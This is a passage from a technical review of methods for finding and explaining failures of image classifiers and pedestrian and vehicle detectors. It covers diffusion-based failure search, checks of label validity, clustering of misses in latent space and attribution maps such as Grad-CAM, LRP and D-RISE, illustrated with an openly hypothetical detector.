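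This was a favourable test, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had chosen brightness partly because the generator already encoded it. The search also contributed little. In a classifier with 30% of its training images mislabelled, about 1,000 of 2,000 random images already matched the planted fault, and the search raised this to about 1,200.

The method can only find failures on images that the generator can produce. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the generator produced only blurred images, so the researchers could not test a classifier. A street scene is far more complex than a cropped traffic sign, so failure searches for object detectors mostly use diffusion models.

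### Repainting the surroundings

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. An inpainting model does this for only part of an image and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, a study led from the US research organisation MITRE, used this to change everything except the vehicle. A segmentation model outlines the car, and the diffusion model repaints the rest according to a prompt such as an autumn scene with fog. At each step, the method also adjusts the noise ε to increase the detector's loss L:

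ε′ = ε + α · ∂L/∂ε

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The prompts covered fog, glare, night, rain, snow and dust storms, and the objects were a white car, a lorry and a drone.

The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images by missing a vehicle, assigning the wrong class or detecting an object that wasn't there. Low contrast, fog and autumn foliage were common in these images, while harmless ones tended to have high contrast and bright green foliage. When a strip of road was visible behind the car's roof, the detector often mistook the car for a truck. Failures persisted after the researchers changed the car's colour or the season to winter. They also persisted in videos generated from the failing images, but this is weak evidence because the video model is designed to preserve the appearance of its first frame.

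Zarei and colleagues report no failure rate for images generated without steering, so it is unclear how much the steering helped. They also checked realism only indirectly, by measuring how similar the generated images were to the original photograph, and found no significant difference between failing and harmless images. This suggests that the failing images were no less realistic than the others, but both could be unrealistic. Some images contained uneven road markings or unnatural text.

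Leaving the vehicle's pixels unchanged should keep its label correct, but it also preserves the original lighting, so a car photographed in daylight stays brightly lit in a night scene. The method could therefore miss the invented detector's weak response to dark silhouettes, because painting a low sun behind a normally lit pedestrian would not darken the pedestrian.

The label can also be wrong. Boreiko and colleagues found that a standard inpainting model tends to extend a car beyond its outline and turn it into a larger object, so a detector that reports a truck may be right. They reduced the problem by retraining the model on street scenes.

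Their pipeline, SCROD, sets the car's type, colour, angle, size and background one at a time instead of steering towards failures. For each combination, it generates several images from different random numbers, which shows whether an error persists. One detector classified a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 images. When the researchers made the SUV larger, the detector recognised a car in 13 of 16. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) describes SCROD's successor, which arranges several cars on a map and projects them into the camera's view. Researchers can then test how detectors handle cars that partly hide each other.

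More recent searches are much more efficient. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, train a small add-on network for each image that steers the diffusion model until the detector's output changes. On driving scenes, this changed all of the YOLOv8 detector's top five predictions, compared with 72% for an earlier method, and needed about 6 runs of the detector per image instead of 232. However, an output counted as a failure if it differed from the detector's output on the starting image, and no human labelled the driving scenes to confirm that the new output was wrong.

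### Whether the image still matches its label

A search for images that a network misclassifies will also find images whose labels are wrong. For example, a search that starts from a handwritten 4 can easily change the classifier's answer by closing the top of the digit, which turns it into a 9. The classifier then correctly answers "9", but the search records a failure because the image is still labelled "4".

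*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used 364 human assessors to measure how often this happens. Two assessors looked at each failing image and said what it showed, or that it showed nothing of the right kind. The table gives some results for the larger of two search steps.

| Images | Generator | Failing images | Both assessors found valid | Also kept their label |
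|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Variational autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| House numbers | Variational autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| House numbers | Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Diffusion model | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion model | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | Diffusion model | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The share of confirmed failures ranged from 4% for house numbers to 86% for pizzas. Speth and colleagues report no such check, so the number of real failures among their images is unknown. Their generator may preserve labels better than those autoencoders because it receives the class as an input. Speth and colleagues also conclude that their method is especially efficient on well-trained networks. However, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which failing images were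 more likely to be invalid when the tested network was good, so some of the larger gain on accurate classifiers could come from invalid images.

Human assessment is slow, so researchers also measure how far generated images are from real data. In one common check, they train an autoencoder on real images and reject any generated image that it can't reconstruct well. In the digit experiments of Chen and colleagues, such a check accepted about 95% of the failing images. Ten people judged about 90% to be valid digits but only about 70% to still be the original digit. Measuring the distance to real data doesn't reveal that a 4 has become a 9, because the image still looks like an ordinary digit.

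The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Weissl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between FID and human ratings of realism, and relied on FID for their driving scenes. But the ratings were for images of everyday things such as fish and pizzas. FID also gives one score for the whole set, so it can't identify which individual images are unusable.

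Another check is to run several detectors on the same image. In one of the SCROD tests, Faster R-CNN always classified a particular sports car as an aeroplane, while RetinaNet did so in 4% of the images and a large YOLO model never did. This suggests that the images did show a car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies a similar check to simulators, counting a failure as valid only if it recurs in three of them. However, comparing detectors would discard any weakness that all of them share, and three simulators may render low sun badly in the same way.

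The most convincing way to check a perception network's failure found with generated images is to look for the same condition in real recordings. If generated images suggest that the invented detector misses people in front of a low sun, its developers can check its recall on recorded images of such people, which is indeed lower than elsewhere. To check a half-hidden person with a pram in low sun, they would first have to record more examples or stage the scene with a dummy.

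### Existence and frequency

One valid image with a correct label on which the network fails is enough to show that a weakness exists. The number of such images does not measure how often the network fails on the road, because it depends on how the search is run. The conventional traffic-sign classifier failed on about 8% of random images and on 76% after the standard search. When Speth and colleagues allowed larger shifts and more updates, the failure rate rose to 97% for the same classifier.

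The miss rate on the road, like overall recall, depends on how common each condition is. Realistic images generated without steering might give a rough estimate of the miss rate in one condition, but the share of pedestrians who appear in that condition has to come from driving data. The invented detector's misses in low sun add 2 percentage points to its overall miss rate in the test set, but would add only 0.2 points on roads where 1% of pedestrians appear in low sun.

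A search that finds no failures does not prove the network is safe. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) repeated simulated tests on a physical robot. The simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures, and 28 changes that looked harmless in simulation made the robot leave its permitted area.

The developers of the hypothetical detector therefore list generated failures separately from the 600 recorded misses. They can use both to look for causes, but they count only the recorded misses towards a miss rate.

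## Grouping failures by their position in latent space

The developers of the invented detector have 300 misses in the discovery half of their test set. Many of these misses probably share a cause, but the developers don't yet know how many causes there are or which misses share one. To find out, they turn each pedestrian into an embedding, reduce the number of dimensions, and look for regions where misses lie close together. A person then inspects a few images from each region. A poor choice at any of these steps can produce tidy groups whose members share no cause.

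### Whose features to use

The embeddings can come from the network under test or from a separate network trained on other images. The tested network's features show which inputs it represents similarly. But if it never learned to represent dark silhouettes, it may scatter them among litter bins and tree trunks, so that its failures form no group. Using its features also requires access to its internals, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. Partly for this reason, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate network in its method, SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction).

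In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) compared the two options on image classifiers with known weaknesses. Using the same grouping method for each set of embeddings, they checked how many of the ten images most strongly assigned to a group were examples of the weakness. On ordinary photographs, the large pretrained networks CLIP (trained on images paired with text) and BiT (trained on images alone) did equally well, and both beat the tested classifier's own features by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a shortcut, such as recognising birds by the sky behind them. A classifier that relies on the sky has to represent it, so its own features separate images with sky from images without.

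Groups based on a separate network's features describe the images, but not necessarily how the tested network processes them. Two missed pedestrians can have similar CLIP features even though the detector missed them for different reasons. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, acknowledge this limitation of their method, Barlow, which takes its features from a separate network trained to withstand small pixel changes because such features are easier to visualise. If developers have access to features from both the tested network and a separate one, it seems sensible to group the failures using each and start with the groups that appear in both.

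### Embedding pedestrians with their surroundings

Most grouping methods were designed for classifiers and embed the whole image, which works when the image has one main subject. A street scene may contain one pedestrian the detector finds and another it misses, and an embedding of the whole frame puts both at the same point. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds the object's box and a region twice its size, and joins the two embeddings. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car. The box shows only barrels, but the larger region shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the error.

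A region twice the size of a missed pedestrian's annotated box would show the kerb and the bright sky behind the person's head, but might not show the sun.

Pedestrians' size can also affect performance so strongly that a search finds little else. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) therefore excluded small pedestrians, who are often far away or partly hidden, when it examined three pedestrian networks using cropped images of people. Developers whose detector has to find people at 60 metres can't do this, but they could group each range of heights separately. The study also padded the crops to make them square, because CLIP's preprocessing would otherwise have changed people's proportions.

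### Reducing the number of dimensions

Embeddings from the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have 512 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively. With so many dimensions, distances between points tend to become similar, which makes dense regions hard to find.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It keeps only the first few directions. PCA is fast, but using it assumes that the largest differences matter most. If brightness and body size account for most of the variation, PCA may discard the subtle differences that distinguish a rare cause of failure.

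UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its near neighbours, then arranges the points in fewer dimensions while changing the links as little as possible. How close a neighbour must be depends on how crowded the area is. UMAP can follow curved structures that PCA would flatten, but it relies on neighbours in the original space being alike in a way that matters. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), which compares 99 pipelines, identifies UMAP's main limitation as its failure to preserve density. This is a problem for the many clustering algorithms that look for dense regions. UMAP can also break a gradual change, such as from overcast to low sun, into separate groups.

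In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) plotted embeddings of faces, chest X-rays and driving scenes with both UMAP and PCA. They saw much clearer clusters with UMAP and took this as a sign that links between neighbours capture similarity better than straight-line distances do. The plots alone are weak evidence for this, because UMAP keeps neighbours together and so tends to produce clearer clusters whether or not the clusters are meaningful.

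There is no agreed number of dimensions to keep. SAFE keeps 256 with PCA, VISLIX keeps 10 with UMAP, and the 2023 comparison used 10 with PCA and 2 with UMAP. For SAFE, the researchers tried powers of two up to 256 and the largest did best, so an even larger number might have done better. They judged the results by the silhouette index, which is calculated for each point as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

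Here a is the point's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Values near 1 mean the groups are compact and well separated. The index measures only geometry, so groups of people on the same street can score as well as groups that share a cause of failure.

### Clustering the points

K-means requires the developers to choose the number of groups, K. It then places K centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. The method favours compact, roughly round groups and assigns every miss to one of them, including misses that resemble no others. Since nobody knows the number of causes in advance, the 2023 comparison tried values of K from 5 to 35 and chose the one beyond which adding groups reduced the distances only slightly.

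DBSCAN groups points by density instead. A point is a core point if it has at least a minimum number of neighbours, MinPts, within a radius ε. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same group, along with their neighbours, and all other points count as noise. The groups can have any shape, and developers don't need to know their number in advance. However, DBSCAN uses the same radius everywhere, so a radius that suits a dense group of similar people at one crossing may break up a looser group of people in low sun. HDBSCAN instead considers many radii and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range.

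Both density-based algorithms can discard a rare cause as noise. Among the failures of a network that estimates gaze direction, Attaoui and colleagues found ten images with the eye in an unusual position. These images form a group if MinPts is 10 or less and become noise if it is higher. In the invented test set, a cause behind only six misses could not form a group of its own with a MinPts of 9. A rare cause may still be dangerous, so the developers should look through the noise too, and perhaps cluster it again with a lower MinPts.

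Several other problems are visible in the groups themselves:

| What the developers see | Probable reason | What they can try |
|---|---|---|
| A group comes from one street, and the detector's miss rate there is ordinary | The embeddings mainly describe the place | A smaller region around each pedestrian |
| A group contains only small pedestrians | Size dominates the embeddings | Separate groupings by height |
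| One group contains most of the misses | ε is too large, or K is too small | A smaller ε, a larger K, or HDBSCAN |
| Most misses count as noise | ε is too small, or MinPts is too high | A larger ε or a lower MinPts |
| The groups change with the random starting point | The algorithm imposes structure that the data lack | Keeping only groups that recur |

### Measuring a group

Clustering the misses shows which ones are similar, but not whether the detector fails unusually often on that kind of pedestrian. Suppose 60 misses show people with umbrellas, and the detector misses 6% of all other pedestrians. If it correctly detected another 940 people with umbrellas, its miss rate for them is also 6%. Developers therefore need to count the correct detections in the same region of latent space. Yan and colleagues add a correct detection to a group if it is close enough to one of the group's failures.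 The limit is the average distance between a failure in the group and its nearest neighbour in that group.

Singla and colleagues define two measures for a group C within a test set S:

Error rate: ER(C) = failures in C / inputs in C

Error coverage: EC(C) = failures in C / failures in S

The base error rate, ER(S), is the error rate of the whole set. In one region of the discovery half, the detector missed 40 of 200 pedestrians. The region's error rate is therefore 20%, compared with a base error rate of 300/4,980, or 6.0%. Its error coverage is 40/300, or 13.3%. Eliminating all 40 misses would reduce the overall miss rate only to 5.2%.

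The 20% may be too high, because the developers drew the region around the misses. A tighter boundary could exclude half the pedestrians and still contain all 40 misses, which would double the error rate. The developers can get a fair estimate by applying the same boundary to the held-out half.

A high error rate suggests a specific weakness, and high error coverage means that repairing it would remove many failures. Barlow ranks groups by the product of the two, the importance value:

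IV(C) = ER(C) · EC(C)

For the region with 40 misses, the importance value is 0.20 · 0.133, or 0.027. A region with eight misses among ten pedestrians has a higher error rate but an importance value of only 0.021. But the product favours large groups. The entire discovery half, treated as one group, would score 0.060 although it does not single out any part of the data. The importance value is therefore useful only for ranking groups from the same division of the data.

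Barlow groups images with a small decision tree instead of a clustering algorithm. The tree splits the images by whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so a simple rule defines each group, and each group contains both correct and failing images from the start. In one example, an image classifier failed on 30.9% of the purses in its training data. Singla and colleagues split the purses by a feature that seems to respond to buckles. The group in which the feature was weak had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64.1% of the failures. The other group's error rate works out at about 21%.

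Purity and cause coverage measure something different, namely how well the groups match the real causes. For these measures, C contains only failures, and C_f is the part of C with cause f:

Purity: P(C) = max over all f of |C_f| / |C|

Cause coverage = causes that account for most of at least one group / all known causes

If low sun caused 36 of the 40 misses in the region, the group's purity would be 90%. If the detector had five known causes of failure and three of them each dominated at least one group, cause coverage would be 60%. Neither figure is enough by itself, because purity reaches 100% if every miss forms its own group, and a cause counts as covered even if most of its misses fall outside the groups it dominates.

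Calculating these two measures requires knowing the causes of the failures, so researchers usually introduce the causes themselves. In their 2023 comparison, Attaoui and colleagues made the networks fail on images they had previously handled correctly, for instance by darkening or blurring the images or drawing sunglasses on a driver. Introduced causes are probably easier to separate than natural ones, because all images with the same introduced cause are altered in the same way.

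### SAFE and its six test networks

SAFE groups only the failing images, in four steps:

1. Resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it through VGG-16, which has learned from the general photo collection ImageNet. This gives 512 features per image.
2. Reduce the 512 features to 256 with PCA.
3. Choose DBSCAN's settings automatically. For ε, SAFE sorts the distances between each image and its nearest neighbour and takes the value at which they begin to rise sharply. For MinPts, it tries several values and keeps the one with the highest silhouette index.
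4. Run DBSCAN and show an engineer about five images from each group.

For a network that estimates the position of a driver's head, the procedure selected ε = 0.9 and MinPts = 9 and divided 1,580 failing images into 20 groups.

Attaoui and colleagues tested SAFE on six networks. Four support systems for monitoring people inside the car, which are under development at IEE, a maker of in-car sensors. These networks determine gaze direction, whether the eyes are open, head position, and the location of facial features, and they used computer-generated images. The other two used photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and the other to decide whether a person wears glasses. None of the six detects pedestrians in street scenes. Their images mostly show a single face, eye or sign, so the networks hardly have to separate an object from its surroundings.

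For three networks, the researchers used the simulator's settings to compare the groups with causes they expected, such as a gaze direction on the border between two classes or a head turned so far that part of the face is hidden. The table gives median results over ten trainings for SAFE and results from a single run for HUDD, the team's earlier method, which groups failures by attribution maps of the network's internal units.

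| Network | Failing images (SAFE) | Groups (SAFE) | Groups that match an expected cause, SAFE / HUDD | Expected causes covered, SAFE / HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,602 | 25 | 86% / 86% | 92% / 71% |
| Open or closed eyes | 492 | 26 | 100% / 57% | 64% / 50% |
| Head position | 1,519 | 24 | 90% / 88% | 80% / 60% |

SAFE covered more of the expected causes for all three networks, but the test was lenient. A group matched a cause if one of the simulator's settings varied much less within the group than among all failures and averaged close to an expected value. For gaze direction, the borders between classes are 45 degrees apart, and "close" meant within a quarter of that distance of a border. Half of all angles meet this condition, so a group of similar images could match by chance.

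The head-position network was also right on only 44% of its test images. Dense groups are much easier to find among 1,500 failures than among the invented detector's 300 misses. For the glasses network, SAFE divided about 800 failures into two groups, and an engineer would probably learn little from them.

### Searching for similarity and errors together

SAFE selects the failures first and then looks for similar ones. Slice discovery methods start from all labelled images, including those the network predicted correctly, and look for groups of similar images on which the network often fails, called error slices.

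Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, does this with a mixture model. The model assumes that each image comes from one of several groups, and that each group has its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions. An algorithm adjusts the groups to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms are the probabilities of the embedding, label and prediction within that group. If γ is zero, the labels and predictions have no effect and the model groups images only by appearance. With a very large γ, it would group them mainly by type of error. A moderate value might isolate images of empty sky for which the classifier predicts a bird.

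Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The known weakness in each setting was a rare subclass, a misleading correlation, or a subclass with many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. For misleading correlations in photographs, simply sorting images by correct label and prediction worked better than the mixture model. This makes sense, since a classifier that recognises birds by the sky will make most of its false detections on skies without birds.

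Yu and colleagues measure similarity in a different way. They link each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the space of CLIP embeddings, and define a group's manifold compactness as

MC(C) = (1/|C|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in C

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the ten nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. The result is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same group. A value of 10 would mean that no member has a close neighbour outside the group.

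Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ · Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the network's loss on image i. The first sum rewards large errors and the second rewards images that are neighbours, while λ sets the balance. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share α of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the group. To find another group, the developers remove the first and run the search again.

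One test of the second sum used a classifier for blond hair that recognised 76.4% of blond people overall. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the compactness of the group found by the search from 2.9 to 8.1, while accuracy in the group rose slightly, from 27.8% to 33.8%. The sample images from the group found with λ at 2 all showed men, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women.

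Yu and colleagues then compared MCSD with three other methods in the 886 publicly available settings of Domino's benchmark. The table shows what share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a group belonged to the known weakness.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
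| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, as expected of a method that maximises it. The table is better evidence because the known weaknesses were defined independently of compactness. However, more than half of MCSD's top images for misleading correlations did not belong to the weakness.

MCSD needs only a loss for each input, so it also works with detectors, unlike Domino, which needs a classifier's predictions. Yu and colleagues applied it to YOLOv7 on BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The detector's average precision for pedestrians was 71.4 overall and 53.8 in the group that MCSD found. For traffic lights, the figures were 69.2 and 57.3. All the sample images from both groups were taken at night. Spotlight found a traffic-light group with an even lower average precision, 46.3, but its images had less in common. MCSD can therefore find a real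 condition in driving data, although most developers would have tested at night anyway. It seems to have grouped whole frames here, which would favour broad conditions such as darkness over details of a single pedestrian.

The developers also have to choose the size of the group in advance, and MCSD fills it whether or not a weakness of that size exists. Yu and colleagues set α to 5% for datasets with fewer than 5,000 images. In the discovery half, 5% would be 249 pedestrians, enough to hold the whole region with 40 misses. But if a weakness affected only 30 pedestrians, the group would also contain 219 others, and an engineer who looked at five random images from it would probably see at most one or two of the 30.

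## Using attribution maps to see what the network relied on

The invented detector missed 40 of the 200 pedestrians in one region of latent space, but we can't tell from their closeness there which part of the image matters. It could be the dark clothing, the bright sky behind them, or the lack of a zebra crossing. An attribution map can narrow this down by scoring parts of the image. Researchers calculate the scores from gradients, by passing the output backwards through the layers, or by hiding parts of the image and running the network again.

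### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of the pedestrian score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. However, these maps are noisy, and the gradient can be tiny for a feature that matters a lot. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.99, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.03. Similarly, the score of a clearly visible pedestrian may be so close to its maximum that a slightly brighter coat makes no difference, even if the coat produced the score.

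Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Such a layer produces a stack of small images called channels, each of which has high values where a certain pattern occurs. For each channel Aₖ, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score f over all positions to get a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

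L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one channel responds to heads and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to stripes and has a weight of −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.8, and this is the map's value. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which the map replaces with zero.

The map is coarse because it has the resolution of the late layer and must be enlarged to fit the image. Averaging the gradients gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, so if heads matter for one pedestrian's score, the map may highlight every head in the street. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying the activation at each position by its own gradient.

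### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. A unit's share is its relevance. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, give the basic rule:

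Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j. The relevance of unit i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds into.

For example, suppose unit j has a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs. One responds to legs and contributes 3, and the other responds to zebra stripes and contributes 1. The legs unit receives 3/4 of 0.8, or 0.6, and the stripes unit receives 0.2. If the stripes instead counted against a pedestrian and contributed −1, zⱼ would be 2, the legs unit would receive 1.2 and the stripes unit would receive −0.4. The total is 0.8 in both cases.

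The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, zⱼ is only 0.1, and the two units receive 24 and −23.2. Variants of the rule therefore add a small number to the denominator or favour positive contributions. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, the variant that adds a small number was among the most accurate at identifying the units that mattered, but its results varied a lot between objects of the same class.

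### Why detectors need a different method

A classifier gives one set of class scores for the whole image, while a detector generates many candidate boxes, each with its own position and scores, and discards most of them. If six pedestrians are in the frame, an attribution map for "pedestrian" mixes all six, so each box needs its own map. Developers can produce one with LRP by starting from the class score of a single box. But the class score doesn't account for the box's position, and a badly placed box can be as serious an error as a wrong class.

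Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, developed D-RISE, which covers both position and class and requires no access to the network's internals:

1. Create 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount.
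2. Run the detector on each masked image and collect its candidate boxes.
3. Compare each candidate with the target, which is the box to be explained:

   s = IoU · class similarity · objectness

4. Give each mask Mᵢ a weight wᵢ equal to the highest similarity that any candidate reached.
5. Add up the weighted masks: H = Σᵢ wᵢ · Mᵢ

Class similarity compares the two lists of class probabilities. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind, and developers leave it out if their detector doesn't produce it. The similarity score is the product of IoU, class similarity and objectness, so a candidate with values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.27. A well-placed box of the wrong class scores low because its class similarity is low. A pixel gets a high value if the detection tends to remain when that pixel is visible.

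The 5,000 runs took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. If the 300 misses in the discovery half were all in different images, computing their maps would take between 6 and 14 hours. That is acceptable during development but far too slow for the saliency-based failure predictors that run in a moving car.

Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps of all the people YOLOv3 detected in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found the highest values on the upper body. This seems to conflict with Khoshkdahan and colleagues' finding that detectors miss pedestrians more often when a hip, knee or ankle is hidden than when the head is. But the two studies used different detectors and scenes, and the average covers only people the detector found. The features that support most successful detections may not be the ones whose absence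 causes a miss. An average can also blend several distinct patterns, which clustering the maps might separate.

### Maps for a pedestrian the detector missed

A gradient or LRP map has to start from an output. If the detector missed a pedestrian because the candidate box scored just below the confidence threshold, developers could start from that discarded box. If no candidate came close, they have no output from which to compute a map.

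D-RISE avoids the problem because its target doesn't have to come from the detector. The developers enter the annotated box with the class "pedestrian" and an objectness of 1. The map then shows which parts of the image supported a box in that place, however weakly. Petsiuk and colleagues distinguish two results:

- **The map highlights parts of the object.** In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack but the map highlighted its straps. The network had found useful features and probably lost the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. A pedestrian half hidden behind another could disappear this way.
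- **The map highlights nothing relevant.** The network has probably never learned the necessary features.

Developers might fix a loss at a later step by changing a setting, whereas missing features call for new training data.

Both readings can be wrong. If the detector finds one person and misses the person beside them, the first person's box may partly overlap the target and supply the highest similarity under most masks. The map would then highlight features of the wrong person. Plotting software also often stretches each map to the full range of colours, so a map whose weights are all close to zero can still appear to have a hot spot. For this reason, it makes sense to store the raw weights with each map.

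When a detector gets a box's class or position wrong, D-RISE can produce one map for the predicted box and another for the annotated one. The difference between the maps shows what favoured the wrong answer. In one case, the detector classified a television as a microwave because of what surrounded it.

D-RISE maps show which parts of an image support a detection, but a detector can also miss an object because something else in the image interferes. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) looks for these interfering regions in the failures of Grounding DINO. For one missed object, the search pointed to a corkboard. This approach seems better suited to failures in low sun, where the suspected cause is glare in the image rather than a hidden body part.

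Some evidence suggests that failures are harder to explain than successes. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) took images that classifiers got wrong and searched for a small set of regions that, shown alone, would be classified correctly. The highest confidence they reached in the correct class was on average 86.1% above that of earlier methods. They also found that image regions interact in more complicated ways when the network is wrong, which makes conventional maps less effective. Developers who test a method only on correct detections may therefore overestimate how well it works on misses.

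### Measuring reliance on the surroundings

Networks learn from whatever usually appears near an object, and this can help or hurt. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, a study from Bosch, measured this for segmentation networks. Their method first replaces everything outside the object with a plain colour. It then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that has to return for the network to regain its original score, by choosing a mask M that minimises

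λ · Σ M + (1/|R|) · Σ max(0, f(x) − f(x_M))

The first sum is the area restored. The second adds up, over the object's pixels R, how far the class score with the partly restored image, f(x_M), falls short of the original score, f(x). The number λ balances the two sums. If the object alone is enough to produce the original score, the mask stays empty.

To test the method, Hoyer and colleagues trained networks on images in which one handwritten digit always appeared with a certain background texture, in either the upper or the lower half. More than 90% of the map's values outside the digit lay in the half with that texture. For three gradient methods, the share was about 50%, no better than guessing.

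They then applied it to Cityscapes. The table shows how much of the map's total value fell on bicycles and buildings.

| Labelled as | Network's answer | Bicycles | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

In one image, the network classified the head, shoulders and arms of a pedestrian with a pushchair as a rider, and the map highlighted the arms and the pushchair's handles, which resemble bicycle handlebars. The percentages in the table are weaker evidence than this image, because people mistaken for riders may simply be near bicycles more often, and the table does not correct for that.

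When a map highlights the road beneath a pedestrian, the network may have responded to the stripes of a crossing, a shadow or the kerb, and the map doesn't show which. L-CRP, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, produces a separate map for each pattern. It treats each channel of a layer as one "concept" and starts LRP from a single box. At the chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the others to zero, and continues to the pixels. To find out what the channel represents, developers look at the images in which it was most relevant.

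The context score of a channel is the share of its positive attribution that lies outside the object's box, averaged over n objects:

C = (1/n) · Σ (positive attribution outside the box / all positive attribution)

Suppose a channel in the invented detector responds to stripes, and the developers compute its maps for three pedestrians:

| Pedestrian | Positive attribution, total | Outside the box | Share |
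|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

The context score is 0.80, so the detector uses this channel mostly for the surroundings. The channel's share of the total relevance also matters, because a channel that supplies only 1% can hardly cause a miss by itself.

Dreyer and colleagues found many such channels in YOLOv6, trained on COCO. To detect people, the model used channels that respond to kites, horses, beaches and the spray around surfboards, and to detect frisbees, it used channels that respond to dogs. When the researchers painted a dog out of one photograph, the model no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. Reliance on context also reflected how often objects appeared together in the training data. In COCO,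 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, and switching off the person channels affected surfboard detection more than switching off the surfboard channels affected person detection.

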